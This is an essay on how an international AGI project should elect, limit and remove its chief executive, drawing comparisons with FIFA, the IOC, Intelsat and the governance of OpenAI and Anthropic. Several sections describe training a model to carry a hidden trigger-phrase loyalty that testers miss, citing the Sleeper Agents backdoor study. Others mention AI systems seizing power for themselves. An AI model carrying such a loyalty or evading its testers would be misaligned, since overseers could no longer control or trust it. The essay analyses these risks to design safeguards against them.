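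Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on a board of governors and vote in proportion to its equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the second condition. The project would contract development to one or more companies.

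The draft treaty has no rule on how the project would choose a chief executive, how long that person could serve or how members could remove them. Its list of major decisions doesn't mention the post, so a simple majority would presumably be enough, and the United States could decide alone. By contrast, CERN's convention requires a two-thirds majority of the member states for its Council to appoint a director-general, who serves for a fixed period, or to dismiss one.

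MacAskill's safeguards are mainly meant to stop a country from taking over. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founding government would have access to a kill switch for the data centres, and no country would hold a complete usable copy of a model. These measures might also restrain a chief executive, but only if governments noticed in time what the executive was doing.

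MacAskill tentatively favors a monopoly, mainly because a developer without close competitors could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. He worries mainly about how unusual the arrangement would be, that a bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has since become more hesitant, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, argued in 2024 against merging even the Western AGI projects into one, mainly because that would concentrate power.

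### The cost of leaving

UEFA could threaten to boycott the World Cup because it had its own teams and competitions. A country that left MacAskill's project would start years behind, because members would have agreed not to train the most advanced models elsewhere. If it began training without permission, it would lose its good standing, and with it access to the project's models and all AI-related trade.

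A few members would still have something the project needed. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. The project's output would depend on this minority of members, as FIFA's depends on UEFA. A UEFA boycott would have hurt FIFA as soon as the next tournament began without European teams. A chip embargo would act more slowly, because the project would keep all the chips it had already installed. The kill switches would work faster, but MacAskill doubts that the United States would agree to them.

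Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted a little over a decade. Domestic and regional satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. Dissatisfied customers could eventually go elsewhere, but a treaty banning competing AI projects would remove that option for as long as governments enforced it.

### Fewer people who can refuse

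Leaders need other people to carry out their orders. Even without a statute, those people can check a leader by refusing or resigning, as some did over Infantino's plan to sell a stake in FIFA's business.

Suppose an improper order needs the cooperation of n people, each of whom independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^n, which is about 8 per cent for 50 people and 77 per cent for five. A leader who could hand most of the work to AI systems would therefore be much more likely to get away with it.

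Adding more AI systems would not restore the check, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If the developers had trained the model to refuse such orders, all the copies would probably refuse, which would be a better safeguard than 50 nervous employees, but if they had trained it to obey the chief executive, none would refuse. The check would therefore depend on whoever controls the training.

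In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. They think the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They identify three dangers: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems that secretly do so, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

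Exclusive access could also help a leader who only wanted to win an election. FIFA officials reportedly telephoned associations to collect letters for Infantino. The head of an AI project could use its best unreleased model to study every delegate's interests and draft a separate appeal to each, while a challenger would have only the models the project sold to the public.

### Secret loyalties

A leader with a few cooperative engineers could add training examples that taught a model to favour that leader in rare circumstances, such as when a message contained a certain phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would see normal behaviour. If the model later helped to train its successor, the successor might also favour the leader.

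The first step is technically possible, at least in simple cases. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But inserting flaws on cue is much simpler than serving someone's political interests undetected for years, and nobody has shown that a model can reliably pass such a loyalty on.

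If an AI developer's chief executive could make its model secretly loyal to them, a term limit would lose much of its force. IOC members can change their minds once the president who recruited them has left, as they did after Thomas Bach, but a secretly loyal model might keep serving a former chief executive until somebody found the loyalty and retrained the model.

One objection to this argument is that it assumes AI will reliably do what its master wants. Researchers who doubt that developers can achieve this worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves, and some would consider a coup by a human the lesser evil. But an attempted human coup might also give a disobedient system the chance to seize power, because whoever used AI this way would have to trust it with weapons and communications and would have few people left who could check it.

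Another objection is that having advanced AI does not give a developer command of an army. Governments could keep AI out of their chains of command, and police could still arrest a chief executive who had a highly capable model. This is a good reason to think that a coup would be difficult while armed forces consist mainly of people. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of entrenchment, since a leader can stay in office for decades without soldiers, as Havelange did.

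### Income from AI as patronage

MacAskill would reserve 10 per cent of the project's equity for all countries in good standing and divide half of that equally among them. If the project paid out profits of $1 trillion a year, that half would yield $50 billion, or about $260 million a year for each of 190 countries. FIFA's most recent offer, $25 million over four years, is about $6 million a year. For the smallest states, the AI money could exceed their national income.

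A fixed share leaves less room for favouritism than a grant, but somebody still has to decide whether a country is in good standing. The governors would decide this by a two-thirds majority, probably relying on evidence from the project's staff. A chief executive could influence which countries were investigated. The project would also decide where to build data centres, and perhaps which countries got new systems first, and no formula covers those benefits.

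In MacAskill's design, however, such favours would win few votes. A country with only an equal share would hold less than 0.03 per cent of the equity, far below the 1 per cent needed for a board seat. The United States alone would form what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition for ordinary decisions. A chief executive would have to satisfy Washington, somewhat as a UN Secretary-General has to satisfy the five permanent members of the Security Council. The greater danger would be a bargain in which an American president protected the chief executive in return for privileged use of the technology. A project that instead gave every country one vote would be open to patronage like FIFA's, on a much larger scale.

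### Terms measured in years

FIFA and most UN agencies elect their heads for four to six years. Football changes little in that time, but AI could change completely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

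If that continued, a four-year term would contain 48 / 3.6, or about 13, doublings, and the horizon would grow roughly 10,000-fold. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so by the end of the term the horizon would exceed a century of full-time work. This figure is not a forecast, since the trend could slow down and tasks that long would be impossible to test. But even at half the speed, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold, and the leader would be running a very different technology from the one members had chosen them to run.

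Procedures for removing a leader could also be too slow. FIFA's Council has up to three months to hold an extraordinary Congress after members request one, which is most of the time a doubling takes. Karim Khan was removed as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor fourteen months, or about four doublings, after he decided to step aside. MacAskill's treaty would let its interim arrangements last until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated their interim arrangements after nine years, but the satellites had not made the United States less dependent on its partners in the meantime.

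A monopoly might also develop AI more slowly than today's competing companies, which is part of its appeal. A slower pace would give members more time to supervise the project, but they would rely on its leaders for advice on how fast to go.

### What happened at OpenAI

MacAskill's project would contract out development, so a company's chief executive might have the closest control over training. The project's governors would not appoint or dismiss that person. They could only replace the company, which would take a two-thirds majority. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, so how such companies control their own leaders would matter to the project.

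The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, and that the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

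FIFA's reformers have no equivalent of OpenAI's board, a small group that could dismiss the leader at once without proving misconduct. But the board could not run the company without the staff. Many of them admired Altman, and many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares. Their ability to refuse to work protected Altman from the board. If AI had been able to do their work, the board might have held out. Automation would therefore help whoever controlled the AI systems when a dispute began, which would not always be the chief executive.

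Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that Altman, or someone designated in his place, makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he has more distance from the business than most of his colleagues.

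### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between an independent trust and its seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

| Who votes | What they decide | Who chooses the voters |
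|---|---|---|
| The trust | Four of the seven directors | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| The founders' company | 50.1% of the vote on the other three directors and on general shareholder matters | Its members are the seven founders |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | Anyone can buy shares |

Anthropic says the trustees choose their new colleagues, which is co-optation, as at the IOC. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that trustees serve one-year terms. Such short terms would be dangerous if the chief executive decided on renewals, but the trustees decide themselves. The weight that consultation with Anthropic carries matters more, and outsiders have had little means of judging it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported four days before the company filed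 its prospectus that the trust's governing terms had not been disclosed.

Anthropic announced the trust's design in 2023, but directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan was appointed, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one of the trust's five seats was still empty in late October.

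The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It has to act through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If so, the outcome of a dispute at Anthropic could depend on which side the staff support, as it did at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board committee for nominations and corporate governance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that stock exchange rules normally require an independent committee, but exempt Anthropic because the trust controls most board seats.

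The founders' voting majority has no expiry date, but it ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Its purpose is reasonable, since investors who wanted quick profits might otherwise force the AI developer to take more risks. FIFA's presidents have no comparable right to half the votes and have to win them from the associations. But the founders can't choose the majority of the board, whereas an IOC president helps to choose the electorate. Neither Anthropic's structure nor OpenAI's new one has yet been tested by an open attempt to dismiss a chief executive.

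### Where the comparison is weak

FIFA's members supervise it badly partly because each has little to gain from supervising it well. Governments would have far more at stake in an AI project, including their own security, and could use their intelligence services to monitor it. They might well be more attentive than football associations, or than the agriculture ministries that tolerated Edouard Saouma for 18 years at the Food and Agriculture Organization.

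Secrecy would make a global AI developer harder to oversee. FIFA's plan to sell part of its business became public before anyone had to vote on it, so journalists and disaffected officials could explain it to the members. An AI developer would have to protect its models from theft, which would give it good reasons to restrict what staff could say and what visitors could see. Those restrictions would also make it harder for a board of governors to learn that its chief executive was misusing them.

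The sports cases also concern people who wanted to keep an office. Infantino's influence depends on being president, and Blatter had little influence after he left the post. The head of an AI project might give up the title on time but keep control through a company, a copy of a model, or a model secretly loyal to them. FIFA and the IOC offer some guidance on how to end a presidency, but almost none on how to check that a departing leader has left no hidden means of control in the software.

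## Term, election and removal rules for a global AI developer

These rules would suit an organisation like the one MacAskill proposes, in which nine founding governments own most of a single AI developer and vote according to their shares. The rules would bind the developer's chief executive and, through a clause in each development contract, the head of any company hired to train its models.

Three published proposals supply some of the rules. MacAskill's plan for Forethought has a formula for sharing profits and a constraint on the AI's loyalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a body that would restrict advanced AI instead of building it, though it would also have a powerful head. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes oversight for a project run by the US government, but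 leaves the problem of concentrated power largely to others. Most of the remaining rules are inferences from the history of sports bodies and UN agencies.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| One term of 1,095 days | Inferred from FIFA, UEFA and the IOC |
| Secret ballot even with one candidate, after independent vetting | Inferred from FIFA and boxing, with a method of choosing experts adapted from the US proposal |
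| Benefits to members fixed by formula | MacAskill's plan, with a delay on changes inferred from FIFA |
| Watchdogs with their own budget, long single terms and dismissal only by a court | Inspector and audit teams from the US proposal, protections inferred from FIFA |
| AI loyal to no single person or country | MacAskill's plan |
| Removal by six of the nine founders, or by judges for proven misconduct | Inferred from Intelsat and from past dismissals |
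| Immediate loss of access to models and computing power | Inferred from the risk that a dismissed head keeps control |

### A single term of 1,095 days

The head could serve only once, for at most 1,095 days (three years), including any time as acting head. If members lengthened the term, the change would apply only to later heads.

Counting days in office would prevent another dispute like the one over whether Infantino's first term counted. If extensions applied only to successors, members couldn't relax the limit for a sitting head, as UEFA and the chess federation did. A head who can't be re-elected also has no reason to buy votes for a second term.

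The draft treaty on superintelligence would allow a longer tenure. Its director-general would serve four years and could serve four more, and eight years is a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Departing heads who wanted to keep control would look for a friendly successor, and perhaps for a job at the contractor that let them keep giving orders. The project could bar former heads from working for it, its contractors or its main suppliers for five years, and compensate them. It could also put an end date on every development contract. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* ended the management contract of COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat's satellites, six years after the treaty took effect.

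A short term creates a risk in an AGI project that it doesn't create in football. A head limited to a single three-year term might hurry to build AGI before leaving, to get the credit for it. The best remedy is to let somebody else decide whether to proceed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a board of civilian experts vote at several checkpoints, such as before a training run and before staff start using a new model. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

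### Electing the head

To win, a candidate would need a majority of the weighted votes and the support of at least five of the nine founding governments. The ballot would be secret, and governments could reject a sole candidate, in which case nominations would reopen. This would rule out wins by acclamation like Infantino's.

Weighted voting makes secrecy harder. FIFA can publish a result of 115 to 88 without revealing who voted for whom, because every member's vote counts equally. If one member holds 52 per cent of the votes and the others hold different amounts, an observer could often work out from the totals how each member voted. An outside teller should therefore announce only whether a candidate has passed. Everyone would still know that the United States supported the winner, because nobody could get a majority without it. The smaller members, which have more to fear from a vengeful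 head, would have more protection.

A panel that the head doesn't appoint would check the candidates against a published list of grounds for exclusion. It would give written reasons and decide early enough for candidates to appeal before the vote, unlike the boxing officials who wrongly excluded Boris van der Vorst.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests modelling the appointment of experts on the US board that oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. In an international version, the founders' science academies could each propose several people, and the panel could be chosen from them by lot, with no more than one member from any country.

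The current head would probably try to influence who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, while a fully independent panel may know too little about the dangers to judge candidates well. The same paper cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

### Benefits fixed by formula

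FIFA's presidents gained support by controlling grants, so the treaty should fix what each country receives. MacAskill's formula for countries in good standing would largely do this. Changes to the formula should take effect only after the next head takes office, so that no head could increase payments just before a vote on their own reappointment.

MacAskill would divide half of the reserved equity by population, so the population figures would need to be from a fixed date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that after AGI a country could multiply its population very quickly, either by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and having robots raise the children. The paper gives this as a reason to fix each country's votes, but the same growth would also increase the country's share of the profits.

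The project could limit the favours that no formula covers by releasing models to all members on the same day and choosing data centre sites by auction, although its head could still offer a senior job to a minister's ally.

Good standing is harder to protect. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a country loses it by training a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission, or by carrying out cyber attacks "or other aggressive action" against members. Inspectors can measure training compute, but the developer's head could interpret "other aggressive action" to include almost any disagreement. Judges should therefore decide disputed cases, and a country should keep its benefits until they rule.

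This would let a country that was cheating collect its share for some months. A fixed formula would also prevent the project from quickly sending more money to a country where AI had put many people out of work. Members could set aside a relief fund for such cases, but the head should have no say in who receives money from it.

### Watchdogs with secure posts

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends two oversight teams inside the project. One would audit whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked, and the other would estimate the catastrophic risk the project was creating. A special inspector general with technical knowledge could lead the auditing.

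American inspectors general can demand documents and hear from whistleblowers, but their posts are not very secure. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night without giving Congress the notice the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

The developer's watchdog would need stronger protection. Staggered nine-year terms for nine members would have protected FIFA's committees and would suit the watchdog too. Only a court should be able to dismiss a member. Only three of the nine would then leave during a full term of the developer's head, who would not choose their replacements.

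The court would have to be part of the treaty, because an international organisation normally has immunity from national courts. Each founder's highest court could nominate several judges, and a draw could pick the panel for each case, so the head wouldn't know in advance which judges to cultivate.

The watchdog's budget would be a fixed share of the project's spending. If the project spent $1 trillion a year, 0.1 per cent would be $1 billion. The watchdog's inspectors would also need the newest models on the day the head got them, and a reserved share of the computing power. Otherwise the head could give them an old model and use a much better one to hide things from them.

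A head might also classify embarrassing findings as security secrets or offer an inspector a well-paid job. The court should decide what the watchdog may publish, which would avoid a dispute like the one over Michael Garcia's report at FIFA. Former inspectors should not be allowed to work for the project.

These protections would also cover a lazy or mistaken inspector, who could stay for nine years. Every extra person with access to the models also makes theft more likely.

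### Loyalty to no person or country

MacAskill's draft treaty would let members set limits on the constitution, the document that describes how the AI should behave. One example it gives is a limit to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This may be the most important of the published rules, because members would gain little from dismissing a head whom the models still obeyed.

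The wording would not prohibit a model from secretly serving a company or two people acting together. It would be safer to train models to accept instructions from an office, within its powers, and to stop accepting them from the office's holder once the teller or the court certified that the person had left.

The text of the constraint would also need protection. MacAskill classes limits on the constitution as a major decision, which under his draft treaty takes only two-thirds of the votes, so whoever controlled two-thirds could legally remove the constraint and make the AI loyal to themselves. Removing it should require all nine founders to agree.

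An incumbent would be more likely to leave the text alone and train a hidden loyalty into the model. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments give reason to doubt that testers would find it. The watchdog should therefore keep a complete record of the training data and a copy of each earlier model, so that engineers could go back to a version from before the suspected tampering. This would be expensive and slow the engineers down, and it would help only if the older version was free of tampering.

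### How many votes the United States would have

The number of votes needed to remove a head matters less than who holds them. MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders a combined 15 per cent and countries in good standing a combined 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to countries or companies, but companies would have no votes.

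If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The American share of the votes would then be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, slightly more than two-thirds. The United States could then take every major decision under the draft treaty alone, including amendments.

It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent carries votes. MacAskill says votes follow equity, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members. If that block doesn't vote, the American share of the votes is larger.

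| Who owns the last 23% | US share if the 10% block votes | US share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The shares would be sold in stages, so the second row also describes the project on its first day, unless somebody voted on behalf of the unsold shares. Other countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 percentage points to bring the United States below two-thirds if the 10 per cent block votes, or more than 11 if it doesn't.

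MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits this condition. That may be an oversight, since he describes the draft as work in progress, but without the condition the United States could control the project alone rather than just lead it.

### Comparing the thresholds for removal

The obvious options for the missing rule on dismissing a chief executive are a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and a double majority. The United States could dismiss the chief executive by itself under some of these rules but not others. Under all three, it could block the other members from doing so.

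| Votes needed to remove the head | Could the US do it alone? | Could the others do it against the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds of votes | Not with 52%, but yes with 67.5% | No |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No | No |
| Six of nine founders, whatever their votes | No | Yes, if six of the other eight agree |

Under a simple majority rule, the head would in effect work for the American president. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would need another 14.7 points when it had 52 per cent of the votes. The other founders have only 15 points between them, so it would need the support of almost all of them or some of the later buyers. But the United States could still block any two-thirds decision alone, because it would have much more than a third of the votes.

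Other organisations commonly require a minimum number of members to agree as well. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, gives several examples. Amending the rules of the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries requires the agreement of three-fifths of the members, who must together hold four-fifths of the votes. Such a double majority prevents large members from acting alone, but it does not stop them from blocking a decision, because the vote requirement still applies.

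Under Intelsat's definitive agreement, the largest member could not block an important board decision alone. Its votes were capped at 40 per cent, but that was still enough to block a two-thirds majority. The treaty therefore let a decision pass if either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes agreed, or all but three of the governors did, however few votes they had.

On a board of nine, all but three is six, the same as the number of founders required in MacAskill's summary. His second condition could therefore replace the first for removing a head. Six of nine is a smaller majority than Intelsat's rule would require, though, because its board was meant to have about 20 governors, and all but three would be 17.

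The United States would have good reason to object, because six other founders with average stakes, together holding about 11 per cent of the equity, could dismiss the project's head even though the United States had paid for more than half of the project. It could be offered some reassurance, since the others could not appoint a successor without its votes. It would lose only the power to keep a head whom most of its partners no longer trusted. Later members would have more reason to feel ignored, because a country could buy a tenth of the project and have no say in removing its head.

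### Two routes to removal

The vote of six founders is for cases where founders have lost confidence in the head. Three founders could call it without giving reasons, and the others would have to vote within seven days, by secret ballot, with someone other than the head chairing. The three months that FIFA's Council can take would be far too slow.

A head dismissed in this way would receive full pay for the rest of the term. José Bustani had to go to a tribunal to get his pay. Guaranteed pay would make an honest head less likely to fight to stay and would be a trivial expense for a project of this size.

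To remove the head for cause, the watchdog would bring a case and the court would decide it, without a vote by governments. The grounds would include making an unauthorised copy of a model, hiding test results, obstructing inspectors and training a model to favour anybody. A single judge could suspend the head for 30 days on preliminary evidence. Intelsat's treaty let its board dismiss the director-general "for cause", but a dominant member of a board with weighted votes could protect a guilty head.

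Under both routes, the head would lose access to the models and computing power immediately, and any appeal would come afterwards. From the moment three founders called a vote, the head would need a second person's approval for every sensitive action, because seven days would otherwise be long enough to copy or alter a model. Officials who didn't work for the head would control the access system, and the teller's certificate would automatically cancel the head's credentials.

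Under MacAskill's plan for protecting the models, a dismissed head could do little with a stolen encrypted copy. If the plan proves technically feasible, each founder would hold part of every encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. But the project normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the plan would protect stored models better than models in use.

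Quick removal rules would have drawbacks when the head is honest. Three governments could call a vote and disrupt the project for a week whenever they liked, so the rules should let each government call only one vote a year. A false accusation could also keep a good head from working for a month at a critical time.

### Three tests

A patient incumbent would try to accumulate influence over three years without openly breaking any rule. Under these rules, the head couldn't stand again, pay members more or replace most of the watchdog. The head could most easily influence the succession by giving a favourite the most visible jobs, much as Kirsty Coventry chaired an important commission under Thomas Bach. A line of allied heads could then govern for decades. The rules don't prevent this, but every new head would have to win a real vote and would have more reason to enjoy the job than to obey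 a predecessor.

A patient incumbent would do best to tamper with the training of the models, where success might stay hidden for years. The rules are weakest here because the records and old copies would help only if somebody became suspicious. The watchdog could examine the models at every handover, before the new head started any large training run. The project would lose perhaps a month every three years.

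A dominant state could try to protect a friendly head or remove an awkward one. The United States would need the support of five other founders to dismiss a head, whereas in 2002 the votes of a third of the chemical weapons organisation's members were enough to dismiss its head, José Bustani. If the United States wanted to keep a head, six other founders could outvote it, or the court could act.

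The secret ballot would do little to protect those six. If the vote succeeded against American wishes, Washington would know that at most two of the other eight had sided with it, and it could put pressure on all eight. Some would depend on the United States for their defence, so a government might decide that removing a chief executive was not worth the dispute.

The United States could also ignore the result and seize the data centres on its territory. No voting rule can stop that, which is why MacAskill proposes kill switches and divided models. Under the voting rule, an American government would at least have to break a treaty publicly to keep its candidate, whereas under a weighted vote it could keep the candidate by voting no.

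Deadlock is the most likely of the three problems, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would be especially prone to it. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus for any new decision. That presumably includes recalling the director-general, so a director-general with either government's support could stay until the end of the term. The two governments would also have to agree on a successor.

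Under Intelsat's interim agreement, the United States needed 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. To break deadlocks, this fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement on subjects such as the budget and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In an election for a chief executive, however, a falling threshold would favour the side that could wait longer, usually the dominant state.

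A better rule would make deadlock uncomfortable for everybody. The founders would vote on a successor six months before each term ended. If they still disagreed on the last day, the head would leave anyway and a deputy would take over. The founders would have elected this deputy at the start of the term, by the same majority as the head. The deputy could keep existing systems running and order pauses, but could not start large training runs or release new models. Intelsat's acting director-general had all the powers of the post throughout a vacancy, which could have let a temporary head become permanent.

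The members most eager to build AGI would then have the strongest reason to compromise. Members who preferred a pause would have a reason to prolong the deadlock, but if the United States had agreed to a candidate, five of the nine founders would have to reject that candidate to do so. If that many founders wanted to stop, the project should probably not be going ahead at full speed.

### Objections

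Three years may be too short to learn the job. The head would have to understand the technology, nine governments and a budget of perhaps a trillion dollars, and many data centres would take most of a term to build. Private companies don't dismiss successful chief executives after three years. A permanent staff and a deputy staying on for a few months would preserve some of the expertise, but a leader with ten years' experience would probably make fewer mistakes. The case for a short term is that members could survive a series of mediocre heads more easily than one they could never remove. Members who thought AI progress was slowing could reasonably choose five years.

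The rules could also be too slow in a crisis. According to the research note on voting structures, a higher threshold slows decisions but makes it harder for a majority to exploit the rest. Stopping work can still be quick if it doesn't require a vote. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would let any worried member of staff trigger a short halt, with more senior approval for a longer one. The draft treaty on superintelligence would let its director-general tighten or loosen some limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. The head of an AI developer should have this power only to tighten limits, and should not be able to renew a lapsed order, because repeated renewals could keep it in force for years.

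Some emergencies call for action instead of a halt. If attackers used AI to shut down power grids, defenders might need the project's newest model within hours, before the safety board could examine it. The board could approve some emergency uses in advance, but it would not foresee all of them. In the cases it missed, the rules would do harm, and a trustworthy head who could act without the board's approval would do better.

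The most serious objection is that rules can't restrain a leader who controls the people or machines that enforce them. *AGI and World Government* makes this point about private companies, where a chief executive might outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it once the company had AGI. The head of a public project could do the same. A court order to cancel the head's credentials would fail if the access system didn't carry it out, and police couldn't remove the head from the building if they could no longer get in.

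The founders could delay this by putting people who worked for several governments, and did not report to the head, in charge of the access system, the power supply and physical security. They would have to keep people in these jobs even after AI could do them better and more cheaply, until the watchdog could verify whom the AI obeyed. That would be expensive, and commercial pressure to automate would grow every year. The founders would also have to agree on the rules before the project had AGI, because afterwards the head, or the state that protected the head, might have no need to accept them.
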